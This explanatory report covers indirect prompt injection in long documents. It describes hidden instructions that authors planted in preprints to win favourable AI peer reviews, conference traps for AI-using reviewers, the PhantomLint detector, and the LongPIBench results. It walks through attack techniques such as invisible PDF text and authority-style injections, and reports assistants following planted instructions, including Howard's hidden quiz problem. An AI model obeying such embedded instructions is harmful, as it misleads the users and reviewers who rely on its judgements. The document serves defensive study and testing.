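# Malicious instructions hidden in long documents, and how well scanners find them

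## Injected instructions, long contexts and the three kinds of defence

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on a language model through the material it reads. Someone with no access to the model plants an instruction in a web page, an email, a research paper or a code file. When a user asks the model to summarise or judge that material, the model follows the planted instruction instead of, or as well as, the user's request. The planted text is an *injected instruction*, and a document containing one is *contaminated*. A single sentence can be enough for an attack, and people now give models documents that are thousands of words long.

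### One stream of tokens

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which can be single characters, whole words or pieces of longer words. Google's *Understand and count tokens* estimates that, for Gemini models, a token is about four characters and 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words. At that ratio, a research paper of 10,000 tokens has 6,000 to 8,000 words. Other developers split text differently, so counts for the same document vary a little between models.

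The *context window* is the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that a model can work with at once, including its own answer. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory" that holds the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), all messages so far, tool definitions and results, images and attached documents. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of 1 million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input, and the guide site AI Toolbox, in *Gemini context window token limits 2026*, lists 1,048,576 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A million tokens can hold about a hundred research papers. Researchers use *long context* for anything from a few thousand tokens upwards, so the term covers both a magazine article and a large code base, and the actual length matters whenever someone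 reports a result.

All of this material reaches the model as one sequence. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, write the ordinary case as

Y = g(I ⊕ C)

where I is the user's instruction, C is the context (the document), ⊕ means joining the two end to end, g is the model and Y is its answer. An attacker who controls any part of C therefore controls part of the single string that goes into g. Developers do add labels to that string to mark which stretch came from the system, the user or a tool, and they train models to give some stretches priority over others. But the labels are tokens too. Respecting them is a tendency the model acquired in training, and a tendency can fail.

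*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), contrasts prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a form and the database executes it as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which stop the database engine from ever interpreting the input as an instruction, whatever it contains. A language model has no such separation between instructions and data. The NCSC writes that "there is only ever 'next token'", and thinks it very possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as programmers can prevent SQL injection.

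Early reports of prompt injection concerned people who typed hostile text into a chatbot themselves. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that once an application fetches outside text for its model, the line between data and instructions blurs, and a stranger can remotely affect other people's sessions. They demonstrated this on code-completion tools, their own test applications and Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4. In one demonstration, Bing Chat followed instructions hidden in the web page its user had open. They also observed that manipulated answers are riskier when the user cannot easily check them, such as with large documents.

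### Detecting, removing, ignoring

The first kind of defence, detection, uses a *scanner* to judge whether a text contains an injected instruction, either before or while the model uses the text, so that the application can block it or raise an alarm. The second kind, removal, locates the injected part, deletes it and passes on the rest of the document. The third kind leaves the instruction in the document and tries to make the model ignore it. It uses either a *prompt-based defence* (a warning, a delimiter around the document, or a repetition of the user's request after it) or a *security-trained model* such as Meta SecAlign, which its developers fine-tuned not to follow instructions found in data.

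Some defences combine scanning and removal. PromptLocate, for example, removes injected instructions only after a scanner has flagged the document, so it does nothing about documents the scanner misses. PISanitizer, proposed by Geng and colleagues, runs its removal step on every document without waiting for a scanner to flag it. Fine-tuning requires access to the model itself, which customers of a closed model such as GPT-5 do not have, but scanning and removal can run on a separate, smaller model placed in front of it.

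Some developers restrict actions without changing the text. CaMeL, for instance, uses the user's request to work out which data may go where, and blocks actions that break its rules. Geng and colleagues argue that accurate rules are hard to write, and that such policies don't carry over to tasks like answering questions about a document or summarising it, where the harm lies in the answer itself.

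### Measuring a defence on 200 documents

Suppose a tester has 100 clean documents and 100 contaminated ones, and runs a scanner over all of them with this result:

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 clean documents | 10 | 90 |
| 100 contaminated documents | 80 | 20 |

The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of clean documents that the scanner wrongly flags, here 10 out of 100, or 0.10. The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of contaminated documents that it misses, here 20 out of 100, or 0.20. *Recall* is the share of contaminated documents that it catches, here 0.80, and always equals one minus the FNR.

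These figures describe the scanner, while the *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of contaminated documents on which the model behind it follows the injected instruction. If the model does so on 70 of the 100 contaminated documents without a scanner, the ASR is 0.70. With the scanner on, only 20 of them reach the model. If it follows the injected instructions in those at the same rate, 14 attacks succeed and the ASR drops to 0.14. That rate could differ, because instructions that get past a scanner may be more or less effective than the ones it stops.

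*Utility* is how well the model does the user's job with the defence switched on. Suppose the model handles 90 of the 100 clean documents correctly without a scanner. If a scanner then withholds ten of the 100, the model, at the same success rate, handles 81 of the remaining 90 correctly. Utility falls from 0.90 to 0.81 even without an attack.

A scanner that flags every document has an FNR of zero, perfect recall and an ASR of zero. It also has an FPR of 1.00, so the user never gets a document read. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested nine scanners on long papers, résumés, code and emails, and two of them flagged every synthetic document, clean or not. Someone could truthfully advertise either of them as catching all attacks. Recall is informative only to the extent that it exceeds the FPR. A program that flags three documents in ten at random has a recall of 0.30 and an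 FPR of 0.30, but it can't distinguish documents that contain attacks from clean ones.

An even split of clean and contaminated documents is convenient for testing, but contaminated documents are much rarer in an ordinary inbox. If the same scanner checked 10,000 documents, ten of them contaminated, it would catch eight of the ten and raise 999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. An FPR that seems tolerable on an evenly split test set can therefore make a scanner unusable where attacks are rare.

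ASR also depends on how each study defines success. Geng and colleagues count some attacks as successful if the model's output begins with the attacker's chosen answer, and use another language model to judge the rest. Liu and colleagues look at the model's decision, such as whether it approves a code change, but a model may make the same decision without an injection. GPT-4o approved 27 of 100 synthetic code changes with nothing planted in them, and the plainest kind of injection also produced an ASR of 0.27, so it had no measurable effect. An ASR is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for clean documents, and figures from studies with different criteria are not directly comparable.

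### Why length became a separate question

Researchers first measured injection attacks and defences on short texts. Liu and colleagues report that contexts in the common earlier benchmarks ranged from tens of tokens to a few hundred. A single conference paper can exceed 10,000 tokens. Anyone who relied on those benchmarks was assuming that a defence that works on a paragraph also works on a paper.

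Injected instructions may be harder to detect in long documents. An instruction of 30 tokens makes up a tenth of a 300-token email but only one four-hundredth of a 12,000-token paper, and this dilution leaves a much weaker signal for a scanner that judges the text as a whole. Many scanners can't read the whole text at once because their *inspection window*, the most they can read at a time, is often 512 tokens. Cutting the document into *segments* that fit causes additional false alarms. Position may matter too, because in a long document the injected instruction can be thousands of tokens away from the user's request. Liu and colleagues consider dilution and position plausible explanations for the effects of length, possibly acting together, and say that separating them would require analysing the model's attention or internal representations.

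Length could instead protect the user, because models themselves get worse as their input grows. Anthropic warns its customers that accuracy and recall (in the everyday sense of retrieving what is in the text) degrade as the token count rises, which it calls "context rot". A model that overlooks things in long documents might overlook the attacker's sentence too. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger, and the answer may differ between models and tasks.

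The *needle in a haystack* test is the best-known check on whether models overlook information. In its original form, a tester inserts one unrelated fact at a chosen depth in a long text and asks the model a question that only this fact answers. Repeating this at many depths and text lengths produces a grid of hits and misses, which shows where the model fails to find the fact.

An injected instruction is small and buried, like the needle, but the two have little else in common. In the needle test the question directs the model to the fact, whereas the user in an injection attack asks for something else, such as a summary, and the attack works only if the model acts on the planted sentence unprompted. A model that finds the sentence does no harm if it quotes it, warns the user and continues with the summary. A good score on the needle test is therefore no evidence that a model resists injection.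 It might even count slightly against the model, since a planted sentence cannot redirect a model that never picks it up.

A scanner's task is harder than the original test in two respects. First, the scanner has no question to match the text against, and ordinary documents are full of harmless instructions, such as a request in an email for a reply by Friday or a comment in a program warning the next programmer to leave a function alone. Second, most documents a scanner reads contain no injected instructions. The original test always plants a needle, so it can't measure the rate of false positives, which were the most damaging errors in the worked example above.

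### LongBench

Several researchers testing defences on long text have taken their documents and tasks from LongBench, which *LongBench* (2023) introduced as the first benchmark to test understanding of long texts across many tasks in two languages, English and Chinese. It has 4,750 test items in 21 tasks, which *MiniLongBench* (2025) groups into six categories: questions about one document, questions across several documents, summarisation, learning from a handful of examples, code completion, and synthetic tasks. Each item has an instruction or question, a long context and a short expected answer. The English items average 6,711 words, or roughly 8,400 to 11,200 tokens by Google's word-to-token ratio, and the Chinese ones average 13,386 characters. A companion set, LongBench-E, spreads its items more evenly over different lengths, so testers can separate the effect of length from the difficulty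 of the task. On that set, some models trained on longer texts still performed markedly worse as the input grew.

LongBench contains no attacks, so experimenters add them and use the original items to measure utility. Geng and colleagues, who report that its inputs are 4,000 to 20,000 tokens long, chose six of its datasets: questions about a language-technology paper, questions that require combining several documents, summaries of government reports, summaries of groups of news stories, prediction of the next line of a program, and identifying which of 30 Wikipedia paragraphs a given summary describes. They drew 100 items from each dataset and injected an instruction at a random place in each item.

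Each type of task has its own scoring rule, so comparing utility scores across tasks is of little use. With no attack and no defence, the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1.00 on the Wikipedia task, where the score is the share of exactly right answers. It scored 0.34 on the government reports, where the score measures how much wording the model's summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary can share little wording with the reference. It is more useful to compare scores on the same task with and without the defence.

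Twenty thousand tokens is about 2 per cent of a current million-token window. *LongBench Pro* (2026), a newer benchmark, has 1,500 naturally occurring texts of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. It tested 46 models and found that the length a model can use effectively is typically shorter than its maker claims. A defence that does well on LongBench has passed a test at the length of a research paper, which doesn't show how it would do on a whole code repository or a year of email.

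## Hidden instructions to AI reviewers in research papers

In July 2025 reporters found real-world injected instructions in research papers, planted by the researchers who wrote them. The papers were preprints, manuscripts posted online before peer review, on the platform arXiv. Peer reviewers should read and judge a manuscript themselves, but some give the file to a language model and ask for an assessment. The researchers had written the planted instructions for that model.

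### Eighteen preprints

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) counted 17 papers with hidden instructions to AI reviewers. Their lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Tokyo, KAIST in South Korea, Peking University and Columbia University. Most of the papers were in computer science. The hidden text, usually one to three sentences in white or tiny type, asked AI readers to praise the paper or recommend accepting it. The Guardian's *Scientists reportedly hiding AI text prompts in academic papers* reports that the journal *Nature* found 18 such preprints, and traces the practice to a social media post by a researcher at the chip company Nvidia. *Nature*'s own report, *Scientists hide messages in papers to game AI peer review* (Gibney, 2025), said that some of the studies would be removed from preprint servers.

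Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, also found 18 papers with hidden instructions, by searching arXiv on 7 July for typical wording. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained a detailed outline of the strengths to praise and the trivial weaknesses to mention. Seven papers used identical wording, which suggests that authors copied the idea from each other. Lin found no cases on four other preprint servers or in published papers. Lin treats 18 as a lower bound, because authors could include the instructions in the version they submit for review and delete them before making the paper public.

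The authors who spoke to Nikkei Asia disagreed about whether hiding the instructions was acceptable. An associate professor at KAIST called the insertion inappropriate and said the paper would no longer be presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). A Waseda professor defended the practice as "a counter against 'lazy reviewers' who use AI". Many conferences forbid reviewers to use AI, so on this view the hidden text is a trap that affects only reviewers who break that rule.

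Lin rejects that defence because all 18 instructions asked for something that helped the author, when a trap could ask for something useless to the author, such as a review of a different paper. One anonymous author, interviewed in the Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), admitted not having considered a neutral instruction at the time and said that, in hindsight, it would have been the better choice. But the author added that a trap has to be inconspicuous, because a reviewer who notices an absurd request can easily work around it.

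Lin cites experiments in which injected text considerably raised AI reviewers' scores. In a test of Gemini, however, Lin found that such text had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

### What the conferences and arXiv did

After the story broke, the organisers of ICML 2025 said in a statement of 11 July, added to the conference's *Publication Ethics*, that hiding text to obtain a favourable AI review is scientific misconduct, even though their reviewers were not allowed to use AI. They compared it to offering a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one. They allowed hidden text meant only to detect AI use. A preliminary search found "a handful" of cases among the accepted papers. The organisers reported the authors to ICML's oversight committee and board but did not reject the papers, because the conference was a week away and people had probably booked their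 travel.

Under ICML's stricter rules for 2026, set out in *Peer-review Ethics*, organisers may reject every submission by an author whose paper contains a prompt injection, even if some co-authors did not know about it.

arXiv does not peer-review papers, though it can withdraw one that breaks its policies or attach a note of concern. When Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, went to download Lin's 18 preprints, 17 were still online. In 2026 arXiv introduced a one-year ban for authors who clearly have not checked what a language model wrote for them. The evidence that The Decoder lists for such a ban consists of invented references and leftover remarks by the model, which is a different offence from planting instructions.

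By November 2026 the practice had reached a journal. Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis retracted an article in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* for breaching its editorial policies. The article's authors confirmed that they had inserted the instructions, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026). Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes a second case, in which Nick Brown of Linnaeus University in Sweden found a request for a good review inside a figure in a preprint, in tiny type that blended into the graph. The journal's version of the same paper did not contain the request. This is the pattern Lin had suspected, except that here the request remained in the preprint.

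### ICML 2026 sets a trap for reviewers

The 2025 statement had permitted hidden text for detecting AI use, and the ICML 2026 organisers used such text on a large scale. The conference had 24,661 submissions and two policies for reviewers. Under the conservative policy, reviewers agreed not to use language models at all. Under the permissive policy, they could use a model to understand a paper or polish their own writing, but not to judge the work.

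*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then added an instruction to the paper's PDF, invisible to human readers, for any language model to include both phrases in its review. Software searched the reviews for the two phrases, and a person checked every match, since an honest reviewer might have noticed the instruction and quoted it in a complaint.

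The random draw protects honest reviewers whatever their writing style. Suppose a review happens to contain ten phrases from the dictionary. The chance that both of the phrases drawn for that paper are among the ten is about

(10 / 170,000)² ≈ 1 in 290 million.

The chance of even one false match across 53,000 such reviews, roughly the number written under the conservative policy, would be about 1 in 5,500. The organisers calculated it as 1 in 10,000.

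The organisers flagged and deleted 795 reviews by 506 people, all of whom had agreed not to use a model. Of these reviewers, 398 were "reciprocal" reviewers, who had to review because they had submitted papers themselves. The organisers rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2 per cent of all submissions. They also removed from the reviewer pool 51 of the 506 who had used a model in more than half of their reviews. The first version of the announcement wrongly described all 506 as reciprocal reviewers, and a correction followed on 26 March.

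*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares these results with an anonymous survey of 1,486 people who had served at the conference. The researchers also ran the phrase search on reviews written under the permissive policy, but did not punish anyone.

| | Conservative policy | Permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews, approximately | 53,000 | 34,000 |
| Reviews flagged by the phrase search | 1.5% | 2.9% |
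| Surveyed reviewers who reported using a model | 22.5% | 91.5% |

The rows can't be used to calculate the trap's recall because they count different things. The search counts reviews, whereas the survey counts people, who answered voluntarily and did not include those already caught. Still, the trap must have missed most of the forbidden use. Agarwal and colleagues expected this, since it catches only reviewers who give the PDF to a model and paste the output into the review form. It was also easy to get around once people knew about it, and it was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. The organisers accepted poor recall in exchange for an FPR close to zero, which makes sense when a false alarm could get someone's paper rejected.

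In trials shortly before the submission deadline, most frontier models followed the hidden instruction more than 80 per cent of the time. This rate is high for text no user asked them to obey, but the instruction was a harmless request to use two given phrases. Models might be less likely to follow one that changes their verdict.

### Objections to the trap

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, planted its own hidden instructions in papers in 2026 to enforce a ban on uploading them to chatbots. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) collected the complaints. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, objected that a trap which presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Auer sometimes converts papers to another file format, which made the hidden text visible.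 He initially rejected the first paper he was reviewing because he thought its authors had planted the text, but reversed his decision after finding the same thing in a second paper. He suspects that other reviewers may have made the same mistake without realising. The NeurIPS committee said it was telling reviewers who wrote in not to penalise the papers.

Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same instruction in all four of the papers she reviewed, and in the reviewers' copy of her own. She called the method a "poor mechanism" that puts too much blame on reviewers and does not address the larger problems of peer review. ICML's error-rate calculation assumes a fresh random draw for every paper, so it does not apply to a conference that reuses the same phrases, particularly if those phrases are common in reviews. The examples in The Transmitter are fairly common ones. The NeurIPS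 committee declined to discuss details, saying that this would make the method less effective.

A critic quoted in Briefly's *Major conference catches illicit AI use* predicted that reviewers would avoid the policy that bans AI. Nihar Shah, ICML 2026's scientific integrity chair, disagrees with the critics and told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of colleagues pasting in AI-generated reviews.

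### Invisible on the page, or lost in the text

Instructions in a paper can be hidden by their formatting or by the amount of text around them. A PDF contains data for drawing each page and a *text layer* that software can extract. White type on a white page is invisible to a person, but it is in the text layer, so a model that reads that layer receives it as ordinary tokens. An instruction in normal black type is visible, but a hurried reader or a scanner could miss it in the middle of a long paper.

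Colour and type size hid the instructions in the 2025 preprints from human readers, but not from software that searched for the words. The wording was so blatant that Lin found the instructions with a search engine, and Brown located the text in the figure by searching the PDF for a single word.

### How PhantomLint compares the page with its text

PhantomLint, a tool by Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne, detects instructions that human readers can't see. A scanner that reads only text can't do this reliably, because the text alone doesn't show whether the words are visible on the page. Such a scanner would flag Murray's paper, for example, which quotes many injected instructions in plain view.

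PhantomLint goes through a document one block of text at a time, in four steps:

1. It compares the block with a list of ten typical phrases, using a small language model that measures similarity of meaning, and marks any suspicious stretches, S.
2. If there are any, it finds the smallest area of the page that the block occupies and renders it as an image.
3. It runs optical character recognition (OCR) on the image to find out which words a reader could see. The words that are in the text layer but missing from the image form the difference, Δ.
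4. It reports the overlap, S ∩ Δ: text that both resembles an instruction to a model and doesn't show on the page.

The area read by OCR has to be small because the same words might appear legitimately elsewhere on the page, and OCR would find them there and miss the mismatch. OCR can also read type too faint for a person, so PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas first. The method relies only on the text not being visible on the page, so it doesn't matter how someone hid it. Since PhantomLint checks each block separately, a longer document takes more time to check but doesn't make hidden text harder to detect.

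Murray tested the tool on 3,402 documents:

| Documents | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic PDFs and web pages with hidden instructions | 26 | all detected |
| Real documents with hidden instructions | 113 | all detected |
| Real documents with visible instructions | 6 | none flagged |
| Papers accepted at ICML 2025 | 3,257 | 3 flagged, all wrongly |

The three false alarms give a false positive rate of 0.092 per cent. All came from OCR errors, two on non-English characters and one on text the authors had deliberately set in very small type. At that rate, a scan of all the submissions to ICML 2026 would raise about 23 false alarms, few enough for a person to check.

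PhantomLint's perfect recall shows that it recognises familiar instructions, but not how well it would detect unfamiliar wording. Murray found most of the 113 real documents, mainly CVs and preprints, by searching the web for well-known injection phrases, and PhantomLint's list contains similar phrases. The ICML organisers had found a handful of hidden instructions among the accepted papers, but PhantomLint found none. Authors may well have removed them from the final versions, but the result would be the same if PhantomLint had missed them.

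On a 2021 laptop, PhantomLint took an average of 68.25 seconds per ICML paper and 43.75 seconds per document in the real-world set, which contained many one- or two-page CVs. One such laptop would need over 19 days to scan the submissions to ICML 2026, though several machines could share the work. PhantomLint is fast enough for a conference with weeks to spare, but slow for an assistant whose user is waiting for a summary.

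PhantomLint ignores visible instructions by design, as the six visible cases confirm. This is reasonable if a person reads the page and would object to what it says. But it gives no protection against them when a model processes documents that nobody looks at, or when the reader skips the relevant paragraph. Catching those instructions requires scanners that judge the text itself. A mismatch between what the page shows and the text it contains also doesn't reveal who planted the words or why. At ICML 2026, for example, the organisers put a hidden instruction in the reviewers' copies.

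### A sixth problem on a five-problem quiz

In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) tested invisible text on two current assistants, Claude and Codex. Howard used two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page, with five problems and an optional challenge. The second version had extra material in its text layer, including a sixth problem, an ordinary quadratic equation. In a fresh session for each file, Howard asked for a complete worked answer sheet and did not mention hidden text.

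With the clean quiz, both assistants solved the problems on the page. With the altered quiz, they also solved the sixth problem correctly, though both had noticed something odd. Claude noted that the problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and said it had included it for completeness. Codex wrote that it treated embedded notes to AI as content, not as instructions, but still solved the problem.

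Neither assistant followed the other hidden requests, which were unrelated to algebra homework and asked for things like a cryptographic signature and a phrase from *The Shining*. The sixth problem looked like part of the job the user had assigned, and Howard argues that this let it enlarge the task without appearing to override anyone. Comparing the page with its text layer would have exposed the extra problem, whatever it asked for.

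The experiment produced four answer sheets, one for each assistant and version, so it does not give an attack success rate. Howard could not control how either assistant extracted the text from the PDF. Both assistants took on the extra work, but the quiz was short and did not contain thousands of tokens of other text that could obscure where that work came from.

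## LongPIBench: papers, résumés, code and email

LongPIBench, which Liu and colleagues published in August 2026, uses much longer documents than Howard's quiz, placing the injected instruction among thousands or tens of thousands of tokens of ordinary text. It covers four jobs that people already give to language models: reviewing a conference paper, screening a résumé, reviewing a code change and summarising an email thread. In each, someone who controls part of the text can benefit from a particular answer.

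### Documents and scoring

For each task, GPT-5 wrote 100 synthetic documents in stages. For a paper, it began with a title, abstract and outline, then wrote each section from the title and a summary of the sections before it. It extended email threads reply by reply and surrounded each code change with existing code, commit messages and comments. The real documents are 100 rejected submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2024, résumés from a careers website, code changes from GitHub, and corporate emails made public during the investigation of the energy company Enron.

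| Task | What the user asks for | The attack succeeds if | Clean documents that meet this criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | strengths, weaknesses and a rating from 1 to 9 | the rating is 8 or 9 | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Résumé screening | a summary and a decision | the decision is "qualified" | 0.05 to 0.08 |
| Email summary | a summary and a draft reply | the summary contains the attacker's link | 0.00 to 0.03 |
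| Code review | comments and a decision | the model approves the change | 0.09 to 0.27 |

The last column gives the no-attack baseline as a range over eight models. Hardly any clean paper gets an 8 or 9, so a high ASR on papers means that the injection worked. The ASR on code review is harder to interpret, because some models approve a quarter of the changes even without an attack. For email, a summary that quotes the link to warn the reader about it would also count as a successful attack.

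With 100 documents per task, the 95 per cent confidence interval can extend about 9.6 percentage points to either side, so small differences may be due to chance. Liu and colleagues did not measure utility, so a defence could make the reviews worse without the results showing it. They also gave the model each document in a single call, so the benchmark does not cover agents, which work in many steps and use tools.

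### Attack success by model

The researchers tried six hand-written attacks. The simplest is the bare instruction. The *Combined attack*, a standard test from earlier research, joins several older tricks for diverting a model from its task. The strongest attack, which Liu and colleagues introduced, is written as if it came from an authority, such as the conference organisers. Each cell in the table below gives the ASR on synthetic documents, first under the Combined attack and then under the authority attack.

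| Model | Paper review | Résumé screening | Email summary | Code review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.25 / 0.70 | 0.33 / 0.87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.97 | 0.79 / 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.76 | 0.03 / 0.69 | 0.34 / 0.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 / 0.79 | 0.29 / 0.98 | 0.02 / 0.68 | 0.41 / 0.86 |

The other four small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, had ASRs between 0.76 and 0.98 under the authority attack. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B gave all 100 papers a top rating even with the bare instruction. OpenAI's models resisted the older attacks much better. Averaged over the four tasks, the Combined attack succeeded on GPT-4.1 in 33 per cent of cases, compared with a baseline of 8 per cent, while the authority attack succeeded in 83 per cent.

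It may not work purely as an instruction, though. In the paper-review task, its text also makes false claims about the paper's merits, and a model could raise its rating by treating them as fact. The user would get a wrong answer either way, but a defence that looks for instructions has less to detect if false information causes part of the harm.

Liu and colleagues also tested the authority attack on two newer models and report averages over the four tasks. GPT-5.6 had an ASR of 0.61 (baseline 0.08), which is lower than GPT-4.1's but still more than half. Qwen3.5-9B had an ASR of 0.98 (baseline 0.10), so it was no more resistant than Qwen3-8B.

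On the real documents, the authority attack had an ASR of 1.00 for papers, emails and code, but only 0.42 for résumés. Its ASR on the synthetic résumés was 1.00. The difference may be because the real candidates were further from meeting the job description, which would make "qualified" harder to justify. Without an attack, none of the real résumés passed, whereas 7 of the 100 synthetic ones did.

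An attacker with access to a model's internals can use a program to search for an effective text. Run separately for each document, this search achieved an ASR of 1.00 on papers and résumés, 0.81 on email and 0.92 on code. The authority attack, which needs no such access, did almost as well on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It also worked with four different page templates, with ASRs from 0.70 to 1.00.

### How Meta SecAlign learns to ignore instructions

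Meta SecAlign is a security-trained model with openly available weights, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, start from an ordinary Llama model and change its prompt format so that outside text arrives in a separate message with its own label. They then teach the model what the label means, using simulated attacks:

1. They take an instruction and its data from a general collection of tasks, for example a request for a recipe and the name of a dish.
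2. They insert an unrelated instruction from the same collection into the data. The result is the training input, x.
3. The original model answers the user's instruction without the insertion. This is the preferred answer, y₁.
4. The original model answers the inserted instruction on its own. This is the rejected answer, y₂.
5. Training makes y₁ more likely and y₂ less likely as a response to x.

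The last step uses a method called direct preference optimisation, which minimises

L = −log σ( β log [π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log [π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)] )

π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to input x, and π₀ is the same probability for the original model. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.1. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and L = −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Measuring both answers' probabilities against the original model's helps keep the model from changing more than necessary during training.

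Chen and colleagues built 19,157 such examples. An earlier method, SecAlign, always put the inserted instruction at the end of the data. A large model trained this way learned to ignore the last instruction, even if it came from the user. For Meta SecAlign, Chen and colleagues therefore put about half of the insertions at the beginning.

Training cut the 70-billion-parameter version's ASR from 53.8 to 0.5 per cent on InjecAgent, a benchmark for models that use tools, and from 14.7 to 1.9 per cent on AgentDojo, where agents complete tasks in several steps. The model lost at most 2.7 percentage points across eight measures of utility. When the researchers planted instructions inside 11,000 news articles, the undefended model followed them in 52.9 per cent of cases and the trained model in none.

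Little of this evidence concerns long documents. AgentDojo had a limit of 16,000 tokens and a web-browsing test had a limit of 24,000, but these are maximum context lengths and don't show how well the model handles inputs that long. Chen and colleagues also say that strong adaptive attacks still work and that prompt injection "is not solved".

### The same defences on short and long texts

Liu and colleagues compared seven conditions on LongPIBench and on three benchmarks with short inputs. The third short-input benchmark, Open-Prompt-Injection, consists of ordinary language tasks such as classifying a sentence. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

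| Defence | Open-Prompt-Injection | InjecAgent | AgentDojo | LongPIBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
| Delimiters around the document | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| User's request repeated after the document | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| SecInfer | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| PromptLocate | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
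| Meta SecAlign 8B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.78 |

The three prompt-based defences barely reduced the attack success rate on any benchmark, so input length can't explain their failure. SecInfer (which has the model generate several answers along different lines of reasoning), PromptLocate and Meta SecAlign stopped nearly every attack on short inputs, but let through 45 to 91 per cent on LongPIBench.

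The contrast is less clean than it looks, because the LongPIBench column seems to use a different attack from the one stated. According to the paper's text, all four columns use the Combined attack. But the LongPIBench column exactly matches the average of the paper's task-by-task results for these defences, which the paper attributes to the authority attack. The table of results by model also suggests a mismatch, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, supposedly the model used for these figures, averages 0.65 there under the Combined attack, well below 0.98. If the short benchmarks did use the Combined attack, the LongPIBench column differs from them in attack strength as well as length. The text also gives PromptLocate an ASR of 0.74, while the table gives 0.45, with no explanation.

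On synthetic documents, the trained model, Meta SecAlign 8B, had an ASR of 1.00 for papers and résumés, 0.71 for code and 0.40 for email. The table of results by task lists undefended rates of 0.94 for code and 0.97 for email, but the table by model gives those figures for Qwen3-8B. Meta SecAlign 8B is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose undefended rates there are 0.87 and 0.70. Training therefore reduced ASR on code and email by less than the table by task suggests. It also led the model to score clean papers higher, with 15 of 100 receiving an 8 or 9, compared with 3 for the undefended model.

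On real documents, attacks against Meta SecAlign 8B had a success rate (ASR) of 0.99 for papers, 1.00 for code and 0.42 for email. For real résumés the ASR was 1.00, compared with 0.42 without any defence. Liu and colleagues do not explain why training against injections would make a model easier to manipulate in this case.

PromptLocate did better on most tasks, with an ASR of 0.56 on synthetic papers, 0.47 on code, 0.45 on email and 0.32 on résumés. It begins with a scanner, DataSentinel, which flagged every contaminated paper, so the failures on papers must have come from the next step, finding and removing the right passage. PromptLocate is also slow on long inputs. When Geng and colleagues ran it on LongBench for their PISanitizer paper, it took more than ten minutes per item, against about ten seconds without a defence. It cut the ASR there to 0.05 or less under the Combined attack,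 but it removed so much clean text that the score on the Wikipedia task fell from 1.00 to 0.27 even when there was no attack. LongPIBench has no measure that would show this loss of clean text.

### The length test

The short and long benchmarks differ in task as well as length. To vary only the length, Liu and colleagues kept the paper, attack, model and system prompt the same and gave the model either the abstract, the abstract with two randomly chosen sections, or the full paper. They changed the request only so that it asked for a judgement on the parts supplied.

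| Material given to the model | No defence | PromptLocate | Meta SecAlign 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Abstract and two sections | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Full paper | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.78 |

This design isolates the effect of adding harmless text. The undefended model usually followed the injected instruction at every length, and the small rise in ASR from 0.92 to 0.98 could be chance. With Meta SecAlign, the ASR rose from 0 to 0.78, far more than sampling error could produce. The added text therefore helped the attack mainly by weakening this defence. Under the prompt-based defences and SecInfer, the ASR stayed between 0.90 and 0.98.

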